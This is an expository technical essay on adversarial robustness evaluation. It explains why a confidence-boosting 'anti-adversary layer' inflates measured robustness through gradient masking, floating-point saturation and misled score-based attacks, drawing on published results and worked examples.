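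With $A = 10$, the confidence is 0.99995 and the loss is about 0.00005. With $n = 10{,}000$, the boundary is only 0.001 away, and a larger $n$ brings it closer still without affecting the confidence at all. (The theorem itself is about steepness. A steep slope could also lead away from a boundary, but in this classifier it leads straight to one.)

In real networks too, high confidence doesn't mean that a picture is far from a decision boundary. Kalita and Singh ran PGD with a budget of 2/255 and tested how well confidence distinguished clean pictures from attacked ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.37, which means that the attacked pictures usually had higher confidence. Yet any picture whose label PGD changed is within 2/255 of a boundary, because the original is within that distance and has a different label.

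In adversarially trained networks, however, margin is a useful guide to distance. Ngnawé and colleagues measured both on 10,000 test pictures per network and calculated their rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order. It was 0.75 for the TRADES network that Alfarra and colleagues used, 0.76 for ImageNet-Pre on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for AWP on CIFAR-100. At 0.75, the picture with the larger margin in a pair also has the larger distance about seven times in eight. Two of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks had much lower correlations, 0.28 and 0.43.

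This correlation probably explains much of why the intuition is appealing, but it holds across different pictures in one unchanged network. Multiplying all the logits by 16 makes every margin 16 times larger but doesn't change the order of the pictures by margin, their distances from the boundary, or the correlation of 0.75.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, give a formula that takes steepness into account. For a correctly classified picture,

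$$\text{distance to the boundary} \;\geq\; \min_{i \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_i}{L_{yi}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's logit, $z_i$ is another label's logit, and $L_{yi}$ is the fastest rate at which the difference between them can change as the picture changes. They note that training a network for a larger margin doesn't necessarily increase the distance, for example when the network's output changes rapidly near the boundary.

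In the linear example, the base margin is 0.2 and the rate is 10, so the distance is at least 0.2/10 = 0.02, and here it is exactly 0.02. Multiplying the logits by 16 raises the margin to 3.2 and the rate to 160, and 3.2/160 is still 0.02.

The layer also raises the margin to 3.2, but the slope around the picture is still 10. Dividing the margin by this slope is not a valid way to calculate the distance to the boundary, because the boosted margin jumps by 6 there and no finite slope limits how fast it changes over the whole range. The division would give a distance of 0.32, about ten times the attacker's budget.

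*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) contains a local version of the formula, which needs the rate only within a chosen radius of the picture. The guaranteed distance can't exceed that radius. For the boosted cat picture, the radius must stop short of the jump, so the guarantee can't exceed 0.02, however high the layer raises the confidence.

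## How high confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss

If the anti-adversary layer changes almost no labels, its measured gain must come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and colleagues attribute this failure to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is highly confident almost everywhere, its loss is nearly constant wherever it predicts the correct label, so an attack has little slope to follow. They say this also causes numerical problems. Their explanation fits some earlier defences very well, but it can't be the whole explanation for the layer, because attacks that don't use cross-entropy also fail against it.

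### The gradient of the loss

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for the correct label $y$ is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the second term with respect to the picture is an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the labels' probabilities. Croce and Hein write the full gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

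The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_y$ is the total probability of the wrong labels, and the same gradient can take a simpler form:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

In the gradient, each wrong label $i$ contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct label's, multiplied by its probability $p_i$. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every $p_i$ approaches 0, so the gradient shrinks too.

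With two labels and a margin of $m$, the multiplier is $1/(1+e^m)$. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Beyond the first few units, each extra unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7.

### Why a small gradient is often harmless

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so a gradient of 0.000045 produces the same step as a gradient of 0.27. With two labels and exact arithmetic, multiplying the logits by a positive constant wouldn't change any step of the attack.

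In the linear example, the layer raises the cat picture's margin from 0.2 to 3.2, which cuts the size of the gradient for each pixel value from 0.045 to 0.004. The gradient's signs stay the same, so PGD still moves every value towards "dog" and pushes the picture across the boundary.

With three or more labels, the gradient's direction can change as well. With logits of 2, 1 and −1 again, and "cat" correct, the "dog" term has about seven times the weight of the "ship" term. If all the logits grow tenfold, the ratio rises to about 485 million to one, so the attack focuses almost entirely on "dog", the runner-up. The runner-up is usually a sensible target because its logit is closest to that of the correct label.

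A flat loss hinders attacks that take steps in proportion to the gradient's size. It hinders sign-based attacks only when the computer can no longer store the gradient accurately.

### Rounding and underflow

Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The numbers this format can represent are $2^{-23}$ (about 0.00000012) apart just above 1. They are much closer together near zero, and the smallest positive one is $2^{-149}$ (about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$).

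To compute softmax for two labels, software normally subtracts the larger logit from both. The exponentials are then 1 and $e^{-m}$, and the probability of the correct label is

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

When the margin $m$ reaches 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is half the spacing between 1 and the next larger floating-point number. From that margin on, the sum in the denominator rounds to 1, and so does $p_y$. The exponential $e^{-m}$ itself stays nonzero until the margin is much larger. It drops below the smallest positive floating-point number at a margin of about 103, and ordinary rounding turns it into zero at about 104.

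The same calculation gives thresholds for other formats:

| Format | Margin at which the probability rounds to 1 | Margin at which the smaller exponential becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104.0 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745.1 |

For margins between 16.6 and about 104, the computed multiplier depends on which of two mathematically equal expressions the software uses. Computing it as $1 - p_y$ gives exactly zero, while computing it as the other label's probability still gives a usable number.

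Croce and Hein's form of the gradient contains both expressions, so rounding can reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose that slightly raising one pixel value raises the "dog" logit by 1 unit and the "cat" logit by 3. If "cat" is correct, the correct gradient is proportional to 1 − 3 = −2, so the attacker should lower the pixel value. But if $p_y$ has rounded to 1, the "cat" term is multiplied by zero and the computed gradient is proportional to +1. The attacker then raises the pixel value, which makes the network more confident in "cat".

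The errors begin before the first threshold. Rounding the denominator can shift $1 - p_y$ by up to $2^{-24}$, which is about 0.1% of its value at a margin of 10, 7% at 14 and 53% at 16.

Above the second threshold, every term is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point, however many steps it takes. The gradients for individual pixel values can become zero even below this threshold, because backpropagation multiplies the already tiny numbers by the derivatives of each layer. Athalye and colleagues classify incorrect gradients like these, caused by numerical instability, as shattered gradients.

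Defensive distillation failed for the same reason. It made logits about 100 times larger than usual, so a margin that would ordinarily be 0.17 became 17, past the first threshold, and a margin of 1.04 became 104, which reached the second.

### A network that PGD couldn't attack

In 2019, Atzmon and colleagues published the neural-level-sets model, a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack had very little effect.

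They then divided the network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked again. The network had exactly the same adversarial examples at every scale, but PGD became much more effective at finding them, so its estimate of robust accuracy fell. Because only the size of the logits changed, the experiment clearly shows that their original scale had been hindering the attack.

The other attacks in AutoAttack worked much better on the original logits. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy, while APGD with the logit-ratio loss left 41.16% and FAB left 40.73%. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they hadn't mistaken the zeros for robustness.

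### Losses that avoid the problem

An attacker who can't or doesn't want to choose a divisor by hand can change the loss instead. The oldest alternative is the C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which is minus the margin:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, contains no exponentials, so a large margin doesn't shrink its gradient. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the loss and its gradient by ten without changing their signs. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle.

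Their own logit-ratio loss, DLR, removes the dependence on scale altogether:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{-m}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with C&W and 48.53% with DLR. C&W was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

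DLR has its own weakness, since an attack can raise it by lowering the third-highest logit, without reducing the margin. With logits of 2, 1 and −1, the loss is −1/3. If the last logit falls to −4, the loss rises to −1/6, but the margin is still 1, so the picture is no closer to being misclassified.

The most recent repairs keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits first. Yu and Xu introduced the MIFPE loss in 2023, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

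$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = L\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}, \quad T = 1$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits. Dividing the logits by $\Delta$ always makes that gap 1, which is far from either rounding threshold. The attack holds $\Delta$ constant when computing the gradient, so it can't raise the loss merely by changing the scale.

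The choice of $T = 1$ came from experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a value $t^*$ that the attack recalculates at every step. For a picture that is still correctly classified, $t^*$ maximises

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{\pi_1})$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the top label's probability after rescaling. This is the multiplier on the most important part of the gradient. If $t$ is too small, the first factor is small, and if $t$ is too large, the second one vanishes. Making the product as large as possible keeps the rounding error small in comparison. They call the result T-MIFPE, with the T for "theoretical".

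With only two labels, the condition simplifies to $t^* = 1 + e^{-t^*}$, so $t^*$ is about 1.28. At $T = 1$ the multiplier is within 4% of its maximum, so changing $T$ can increase it only slightly.

Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the neural-level-sets model and two ordinary adversarially trained networks:

| Loss or attack | Neural level sets | AWP | TRADES |
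|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30 | 88.25 | 84.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 79.12 | 63.18 | 55.21 |
| C&W | 40.07 | 60.51 | 53.94 |
| DLR | 45.10 | 60.60 | 54.11 |
| MIFPE | 40.15 | 60.10 | 53.27 |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12 | 60.09 | 53.27 |
| AutoAttack | 39.77 | 60.04 | 53.08 |

On the neural-level-sets model, replacing the cross-entropy loss with minus the margin lowered the measured accuracy by 39 points, to within 0.3 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. T-MIFPE's results were close to AutoAttack's on all three networks, although AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 steps.

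No single loss gives the strongest attack on every network. C&W was weaker than cross-entropy on three of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks attacked with a budget of about 8/255, perhaps because it ignores every wrong label except the highest-scoring one. T-MIFPE was stronger than cross-entropy on all 15, but it lowered the accuracy of a network trained with a method called MMA only to 47.05%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%.

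### Is it always floating-point error?

Yu and colleagues take the consistent improvement over cross-entropy as evidence that floating-point errors are the loss's core weakness. This is convincing for the neural-level-sets model but less so for ordinary networks, where the gains are two or three points.

Rescaling also changes the direction of the exact gradient, because it changes how much weight each wrong label receives. One example in the MIFPE paper has ten logits, with 3.8 for the correct label and 3.6 for the runner-up. The confidence is only 0.43, far too low for rounding to matter. At the original scale, the runner-up receives 62% of the weight given to wrong labels. After MIFPE rescales the logits, it receives 99.6%. Concentrating on the easiest target may well improve an attack by itself, even on a computer with perfect precision.

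Cross-entropy has another defect that more precise arithmetic can't fix. It can prefer a picture that the classifier gets right to one that it gets wrong:

| | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.916 | right |
| Picture B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.799 | wrong |

An attack that returns whichever picture has the higher cross-entropy loss will return A and discard B, which is a successful adversarial example. The C&W loss correctly ranks B higher. It is −0.29 for A and +0.20 for B if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities and B's third label has a tiny positive probability.

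Confidence boosting should make this defect rarer and doesn't rely on it. When a classifier mislabels a picture, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.693. The loss is always lower than that when the classifier labels a picture correctly with a confidence above one half.

### Why scale-free losses also fail on the layer

Attacks using DLR and cross-entropy left accuracies within 1.1 points of each other on every boosted CIFAR-10 network. If large logits were the only obstacle, DLR should have exposed the anti-adversary layer's vulnerability, as it did with the neural-level-sets model.

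The results that Alfarra and colleagues give for different step sizes make the comparison more informative. Each cell shows by how many percentage points the layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, first under APGD with cross-entropy and then under APGD with DLR:

| Base classifier | One step of 10/255 | One step of 0.15 | Two steps of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Pre | 4.27 / 3.74 | 20.09 / 19.77 | 21.11 / 23.70 |
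| MART | 8.80 / 8.23 | 13.49 / 16.10 | 18.89 / 23.74 |
| HYDRA | 11.71 / 11.69 | 18.42 / 20.61 | 20.24 / 23.76 |
| AWP | 7.05 / 8.27 | 15.35 / 17.99 | 16.84 / 20.94 |

With two steps, the layer hindered DLR more than cross-entropy in every row, though accuracy under DLR is lower without the layer and so has more room to rise. If saturation were the main reason the layer hinders attacks, the layer should hinder cross-entropy much more than DLR. Some saturation may still occur, but it can't explain why DLR, which ignores scale, does so badly.

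FAB's failure supports the same conclusion. FAB uses differences between logits and never computes a probability. It was the best single attack on the neural-level-sets model, yet the layer disrupted it more than it disrupted any other gradient-based attack.

A more likely cause is that the attack measures the gradient at the moved picture, which can be much further from the submitted one than the attacker's budget allows.

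Measuring the slope at the moved picture instead of the submitted one makes no difference in a linear classifier, because the slope is the same everywhere. But a neural network's slope varies, so the direction that lowers the margin at the moved picture may raise it at the submitted one.

A classifier for one-pixel pictures can show how this defeats every loss at once. Suppose that the base margin for "cat" is zero at a pixel value of 0.48 and rises with a slope of 10 until it reaches 2.2 at 0.70. Beyond 0.70 it falls at the same rate. The original picture is a cat with a value of 0.50, and the layer takes two steps of 0.15:

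| Submitted value | Base margin | Value after the layer | Boosted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.17 | −3.10 |

At 0.80, the boosted margin falls as the pixel value rises. The attack therefore raises the submitted value to 0.53. This lowers the boosted margin from 1.20 to 0.90, even though it moves the picture further from the boundary and increases the base margin from 0.20 to 0.50. The adversarial example at 0.47 is in the opposite direction, well within the budget.

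The boosted confidence on the original picture is only 0.77, so neither rounding nor underflow is involved. Cross-entropy, C&W and a rescaled cross-entropy would all move the attack in the wrong direction. DLR needs a third label, but adding one whose logit stays constant and very low would give the same result. A random starting point might land on an adversarial example in this case, but that is far less likely with 3,072 pixel values.

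Misleading loss values can make the problem worse, because APGD uses them to decide when to halve its step and which picture to resume from. In the one-pixel example, it would record 0.53 as its best result so far. FAB uses the margin and the slope to estimate the distance to the boundary, and at the moved picture that estimate can be far too large.

### What the official code computes

The sign operation makes the derivative of the shift with respect to the submitted picture zero almost everywhere. So even if an attacker accounts for how the shift depends on that picture, the exact gradient is still the gradient at the moved picture.

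Alfarra and colleagues' code, in the appendix to the 2021 version, gives the same gradient. It computes each step without recording what the software would need to differentiate through it, and writes the result directly into the stored shift. So when an attack later computes a gradient, the software treats the shift as a constant.

A defence can look stronger than it is if the software doesn't keep the records for computing gradients. *CLIPure* (2025) describes a case of this in a defence that cleans a picture by repeated optimisation. The software hadn't built the second-order records needed to differentiate through the cleaning steps, so the attacker received an incomplete gradient, which amounted to unintended gradient masking. Adding such records to the anti-adversary layer wouldn't help, because the derivative of the sign operation would still be zero.

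Athalye and colleagues have a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation for steps with useless derivatives. The attacker runs the defence normally but replaces such a step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. The usual substitute is the identity function, which treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged. For the anti-adversary layer, this gives the same gradient that the code already provides, so the attacker gains nothing from the standard version of the technique.

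The printed code also never clips the moved picture to the valid range from 0 to 1, so a pixel value of 0.9 can become 1.2, which is brighter than white. Outside that range, the network's slopes may be an even poorer guide to its behaviour on real pictures, though Alfarra and colleagues did not test this.

The algorithm and the code show where the gradient comes from. That this location is the main reason DLR fails is inferred from the accuracy figures and from how the layer works. A direct test would measure how often the signs of the DLR gradient match at the submitted and moved pictures, and whether attacks fail more often where the signs differ.

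The inference also suggests a remedy. To attack a different defence that optimises its input, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from all the intermediate pictures, so that the attack pushed each picture towards a wrong label. The first picture in the anti-adversary layer's sequence is the submitted one, before any shift, so an attacker who uses only the gradient at that picture is attacking the base classifier.

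## How Square and other score-based attacks are misled

The anti-adversary layer raised the AWP network's accuracy under Square from 66.2% to 80.7%. Square uses no gradients, so a gradient measured in the wrong place can't explain this gain. But Square depends on the model's scores, which the layer also changes.

### How Square searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced Square in *Square Attack* (2019). For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, it runs like this:

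1. For every column of pixels and each of the three colours, choose "up" or "down" at random and shift the whole column by 8/255 in that direction. This covers the picture with faint vertical stripes and puts it at the edge of the budget.
2. Query the model and record the score.
3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose "up" or "down" again and set every value in the square to 8/255 above or below the original.
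4. Query the model with the new picture. Keep the change if it lowers the score or makes the label wrong, and undo it otherwise.
5. Go back to step 3 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares shrink as the search goes on. In Torchattacks, an attack library, they start at 29 pixels wide on an image 32 pixels wide and are single pixels for the last fifth of the queries.

The score is normally the margin, computed from the logits. Under the rule in step 4, Square rejects any change that leaves the score exactly the same or makes it worse, even if that change could lead to a better score later.

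According to *Square Attack*, the method "is not affected by gradient masking" because it doesn't rely on local gradients. This is reasonable for many defences, since a model with a gradient of zero at a picture can still return a different score when a whole patch changes by 16/255, and Square needs only that difference. But the argument assumes that a lower score means progress towards a wrong label. A defence that changes the scores can make this assumption false without changing any gradients.

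### Results on adversarially trained networks

Alfarra and colleagues ran Square on the full test sets and two slower score-based attacks, NES and Bandits, on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. NES estimates a gradient from the scores of randomly altered copies of the picture. Bandits does the same but also reuses its earlier estimates and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

Each cell gives the percent accuracy without the layer, then with it. For comparison, the last column gives accuracy under the strongest single gradient-based attack.

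| Base classifier | Bandits | NES | Square | Best gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| TRADES | 64.7 → 84.6 | 74.7 → 83.0 | 53.1 → 71.7 | 53.1 → 77.1 |
| ImageNet-Pre | 68.4 → 88.1 | 78.1 → 86.4 | 62.4 → 78.5 | 55.3 → 78.8 |
| MART | 72.0 → 86.5 | 79.5 → 85.3 | 64.9 → 78.0 | 56.8 → 80.5 |
| HYDRA | 69.8 → 89.4 | 79.2 → 87.7 | 65.0 → 78.8 | 57.7 → 80.4 |
| AWP | 71.5 → 87.4 | 80.1 → 86.9 | 66.2 → 80.7 | 60.5 → 80.7 |
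| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| ImageNet-Pre | 40.6 → 58.2 | 47.7 → 55.3 | 34.6 → 42.4 | 29.0 → 45.3 |
| AWP | 39.8 → 57.7 | 47.3 → 53.8 | 34.7 → 46.4 | 29.2 → 40.3 |

Boosting confidence almost stopped the Bandits attack from working. The attack made the plain HYDRA network misclassify 203 of the 901 pictures it had classified correctly, but made the boosted network misclassify only 7.

The Square figures for TRADES are probably a mistake. Both match the accuracy under full AutoAttack, which was 53.11% without the layer and 71.71% with it. On the other six plain networks, Square alone left accuracy 5.5 to 8.1 points higher than AutoAttack. To match AutoAttack on TRADES, Square would have had to fool the network on every picture where any of the gradient-based attacks succeeded. It seems more likely that someone copied the AutoAttack results into the wrong column.

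Excluding TRADES, the table shows a gradient-free attack beating the gradient-based ones, which Athalye and colleagues listed as a warning sign of gradient masking. Square was weaker than every gradient-based attack on all six plain networks, but stronger than all of them on four of the six boosted networks, by up to 2.9 points. The layer hindered the gradient-based attacks even more than it hindered Square.

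Croce and colleagues recommend both Square and a decision-based attack among the checks on whether a defence that optimises at test time is more robust than its underlying network. Using Square alone would have given the wrong answer here, because the boosted AWP network appeared 14.5 points more robust than the plain one under that attack.

### Results on ordinary networks

The largest gains came from networks without adversarial training. For this test, Alfarra and colleagues used a much smaller step of 0.01. They ran both attacks with 5,000 and 10,000 queries per picture, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 500 from ImageNet:

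| Classifier | Clean | Bandits, 5,000 | Bandits, 10,000 | NES, 5,000 | NES, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 93.7 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, boosted | 93.7 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet, plain | 79.2 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, boosted | 79.2 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

With 10,000 queries, NES reduced the plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.8%, so it had found an adversarial example or an original mistake for all but 48 of the 1,000 pictures. Unless the layer corrects some of these examples, the boosted network's robust accuracy on the same pictures is at most 4.8%, yet the measured figure was 72.7%.

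Doubling the number of queries helped Bandits against the plain networks but not against the boosted ones, whose accuracy under attack rose slightly. That rise is probably chance, since it amounts to nine images on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. But if boosting had only slowed the attack, 5,000 more queries should have helped at least a little, so boosting seems to have completely misdirected Bandits' search.

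### How far rounding explains the failures

Croce and colleagues say their numerical explanation also applies to "any score-based attack such as the Square attack". Whether it does depends on which score the attack uses.

Alfarra and colleagues took Square from AutoAttack's code. The Torchattacks version, which cites the same code, compares logit margins unless the user asks for cross-entropy. High confidence alone can't mislead this version, because scaling up the logits doesn't change which of two pictures has the lower margin. Rounding hardly matters either, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 17 are only about 0.000002 apart and two pictures tie only if their margins are at least that close.

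Square would do worse if it used probabilities instead of logits. Once the margin passes about 17.3, the correct label's probability minus the runner-up's rounds to exactly 1. All such images tie, and Square rejects ties. The search would then never move on from its first set of stripes, and every later query would be those stripes with one square repainted. In Alfarra and colleagues' formal notation, the classifier returns probabilities, but the attack code makes it much more likely that Square used logits.

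The numerical explanation fits NES and Bandits better, because they normally compare cross-entropy losses. Rounding also affects them at smaller margins than it affects gradient-based attacks, because they rely on a small difference between two losses. Suppose two copies of a picture have margins that differ by 0.01. At a margin of 10, their losses differ by about 0.00000045, and rounding can distort that difference by up to a quarter. At a margin of 13, the losses differ by only about 0.00000002, so the computed values are usually identical and the attack estimates a slope of zero.

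Margins that large are plausible for the boosted ordinary networks. For them, the layer moved each value by up to 0.02, or about 5/255, and a well-chosen change of that size can greatly alter an ordinary network's logits. Adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to such changes, so this explanation is weaker for them.

### A reshaped score

Square can fail with exact arithmetic and moderate confidence if the layer changes which of two pictures has the lower margin. Suppose that Square has to darken two patches of a picture to make the label wrong, and that the margins are as follows:

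| Left patch | Right patch | Base margin | Boosted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| dark | bright | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| bright | dark | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| dark | dark | −0.1 | −2.9 |

On the base classifier, darkening either patch lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.3, so Square keeps the change. Darkening the other patch then makes the label wrong. On the boosted classifier, darkening one patch raises the margin, so Square undoes the change, and the attack can succeed only if a single square covers both patches. The two classifiers give the same label in every row, and, assuming there are only two labels, the boosted confidence never exceeds 0.97 while the label is correct.

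The layer could produce such a pattern in two ways. First, the boosted margin is the base margin at a picture whose values may be 0.30 away from the submitted ones, and a dark patch may have the opposite effect there. Second, the shift can change between queries. Square changes whole patches by 16/255, which may reverse the gradient's sign for many pixel values. Each reversal changes that value's step from 0.15 in one direction to 0.15 in the other, a difference of 0.30. That is almost five times the change Square made, so it could easily outweigh the square's effect on the score.

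This account is an inference from the algorithm. One could test it by recording whether each change Square proposes moves the base and boosted margins in the same direction.

The results for different step sizes do suggest that something other than very high confidence is at work. These are accuracies under Square, in percent:

| Base classifier | No layer | One step of 10/255 | One step of 0.15 | Two steps of 0.15 |
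|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-10 | 62.4 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| HYDRA, CIFAR-10 | 65.0 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-100 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 46.4 |

For MART, increasing the single step from 10/255 to 0.15 raised Square's success rate by 5.5 points and lowered that of both versions of APGD. If saturated scores were stopping Square, the larger step should have hindered it more.

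Overshooting may be the reason. MART also lost 21 correct classifications on unaltered pictures with the single step of 0.15, the largest loss of any CIFAR-10 network in these tests, so the layer was sometimes creating mistakes. Square is good at finding rare mistakes because it checks the label of every picture it tries. If the layer mislabelled one variant in 10,000 at random, 5,000 queries would find such a variant about 39% of the time. In that case the layer would have made MART less robust, even though accuracy under Square was five points higher with the layer.

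### The SimBA theorem

The theorem that Alfarra and colleagues offer in support of their layer concerns SimBA, an even simpler score-based attack than Square. SimBA picks one pixel value at random, queries the model with that value raised and lowered by a small step $\epsilon$, and compares the losses of the raised, lowered and current pictures. It keeps the one with the highest loss and repeats. (The original attack skips the second query if the first one helps. The theorem uses a version that always makes both.)

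This version of SimBA is equivalent to a known optimisation method called Stochastic Three Points, for which other researchers had already proved a guarantee. Let $n$ be the number of pixel values, $L_0$ the loss at the start, $L_{\max}$ an upper limit on the loss, and $H$ a limit on how fast its gradient can change. If the step is small enough, the attack is certain to reach a picture where the expected size of the gradient is below a chosen target $\rho$ once the number of rounds $B$ satisfies

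$$B > \frac{L_{\max} - L_0}{\left(\dfrac{\rho}{n} - \dfrac{H\epsilon}{2}\right)\epsilon}$$

The theorem then adds a layer that takes one step of size $\epsilon_g = (1-c)\epsilon$ to lower the loss. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, this step partly cancels SimBA's, and $c\epsilon$ replaces $\epsilon$ in the formula. The required number of rounds grows by the same factor $G(c)$ as in the theorem about gradient-based attacks. For example, if SimBA's step is half the largest size allowed and the layer's step is half of SimBA's, the factor is about 1.7. If the layer's step is at least as large as SimBA's, then according to the theorem, SimBA never succeeds.

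One assumption is that the layer changes the same pixel value that SimBA has just picked. A real defender receives one picture at a time and cannot know which value the attacker picked. The actual layer changes nearly all values at once and usually does so twice.

The proof also assumes local monotonicity, which appears in the appendix version of the theorem but not in the main text. Under this assumption, if raising a pixel value raises the loss, lowering that value must lower the loss, for all steps up to a certain size. This rules out any peak or dip in the loss within that range as a single pixel value changes. The assumption holds for a linear classifier, but a neural network can easily violate it.

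The proof's central step is wrong for the layer as Alfarra and colleagues define it. With $x^k$ for the attacker's picture after $k$ rounds and $q$ for the direction just tried, the proof has the attacker move to

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + (\epsilon - \epsilon_g)\,q$$

But the layer discards its shift after each query, so a successful trial moves the attacker's picture by the full step:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \epsilon\, q$$

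In the linear cat classifier example, the picture has 100 values and a margin of 0.2. If SimBA changes one value at a time by 8/255, each helpful change lowers the margin by about 0.0031. The label becomes "dog" after 64 changes, which takes 128 queries if SimBA never picks the same value twice.

Now add the theorem's own layer, with one step of 0.15 along the value that SimBA picked. While the base classifier predicts "cat", the layer adds 0.015 to the margin of every picture submitted. The raised, lowered and current pictures all receive the same bonus, so SimBA makes the same choices as before and still succeeds after 64 changes. The layer's step is nearly five times the attacker's, so by the theorem's reasoning SimBA should have failed forever. (A linear classifier's loss has no upper limit unless pixel values do, so this is an illustration of the faulty step rather than a strict counterexample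 to the theorem.)

In the proof, the attacker also chooses its direction using the base classifier's loss. An attacker who can see that loss doesn't need to query the boosted classifier until the base classifier gives the wrong label.

Even a correct version wouldn't show that SimBA needs more queries against the boosted classifier. The formula gives a sufficient number of rounds, but Alfarra and colleagues treat it as the minimum. That number could be larger for the boosted classifier even if SimBA beat both classifiers equally fast. And if SimBA did need ten times as many queries, or never succeeded, that would be a fact about its search and wouldn't establish whether adversarial examples exist.

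### Overconfident text classifiers

The layer changes the picture before classifying it, which makes the effect of confidence hard to separate from other effects. The temperature-scaling experiments by Raina and colleagues are a cleaner test because they leave every label unchanged.

They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes website. Besides PWWS and DeepWordBug, they attacked it with TextFooler and BAE, which replace words as PWWS does. Attacks such as TextFooler rank the words in a review by how much each affects the correct label's probability. The attacks then change the words in that order, preferring the replacements that lower the probability most, until the classifier predicts the wrong label.

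The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under each attack, in percent. The "calibrated" and "optimised" rows use two different ways of correcting the temperature before the search. In both, the attacker used a corrected copy of the model to find the altered reviews, then submitted them to the uncorrected model.

| Model and attacker | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 | 31.39 |
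| Overconfident | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 | 37.71 |
| Overconfident, calibrated | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 | 31.39 |
| Overconfident, optimised | 17.82 | 20.90 | 21.06 | 31.39 |
| Underconfident | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 | 31.21 |
| Underconfident, calibrated | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident, optimised | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 | 31.44 |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% in every row. Overconfidence tripled accuracy under TextFooler and more than tripled it under DeepWordBug. It also raised accuracy under attack for two other language models and on news articles in four classes, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63% to 84.79%. On tweets sorted by emotion, the increase was smaller, from 5.77% to 16.62%.

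Raina and colleagues explain that an extreme temperature squeezes the confidence into such a narrow range that the signal available to attacks is noisy. For each review, they compared the word rankings from the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means the same order.

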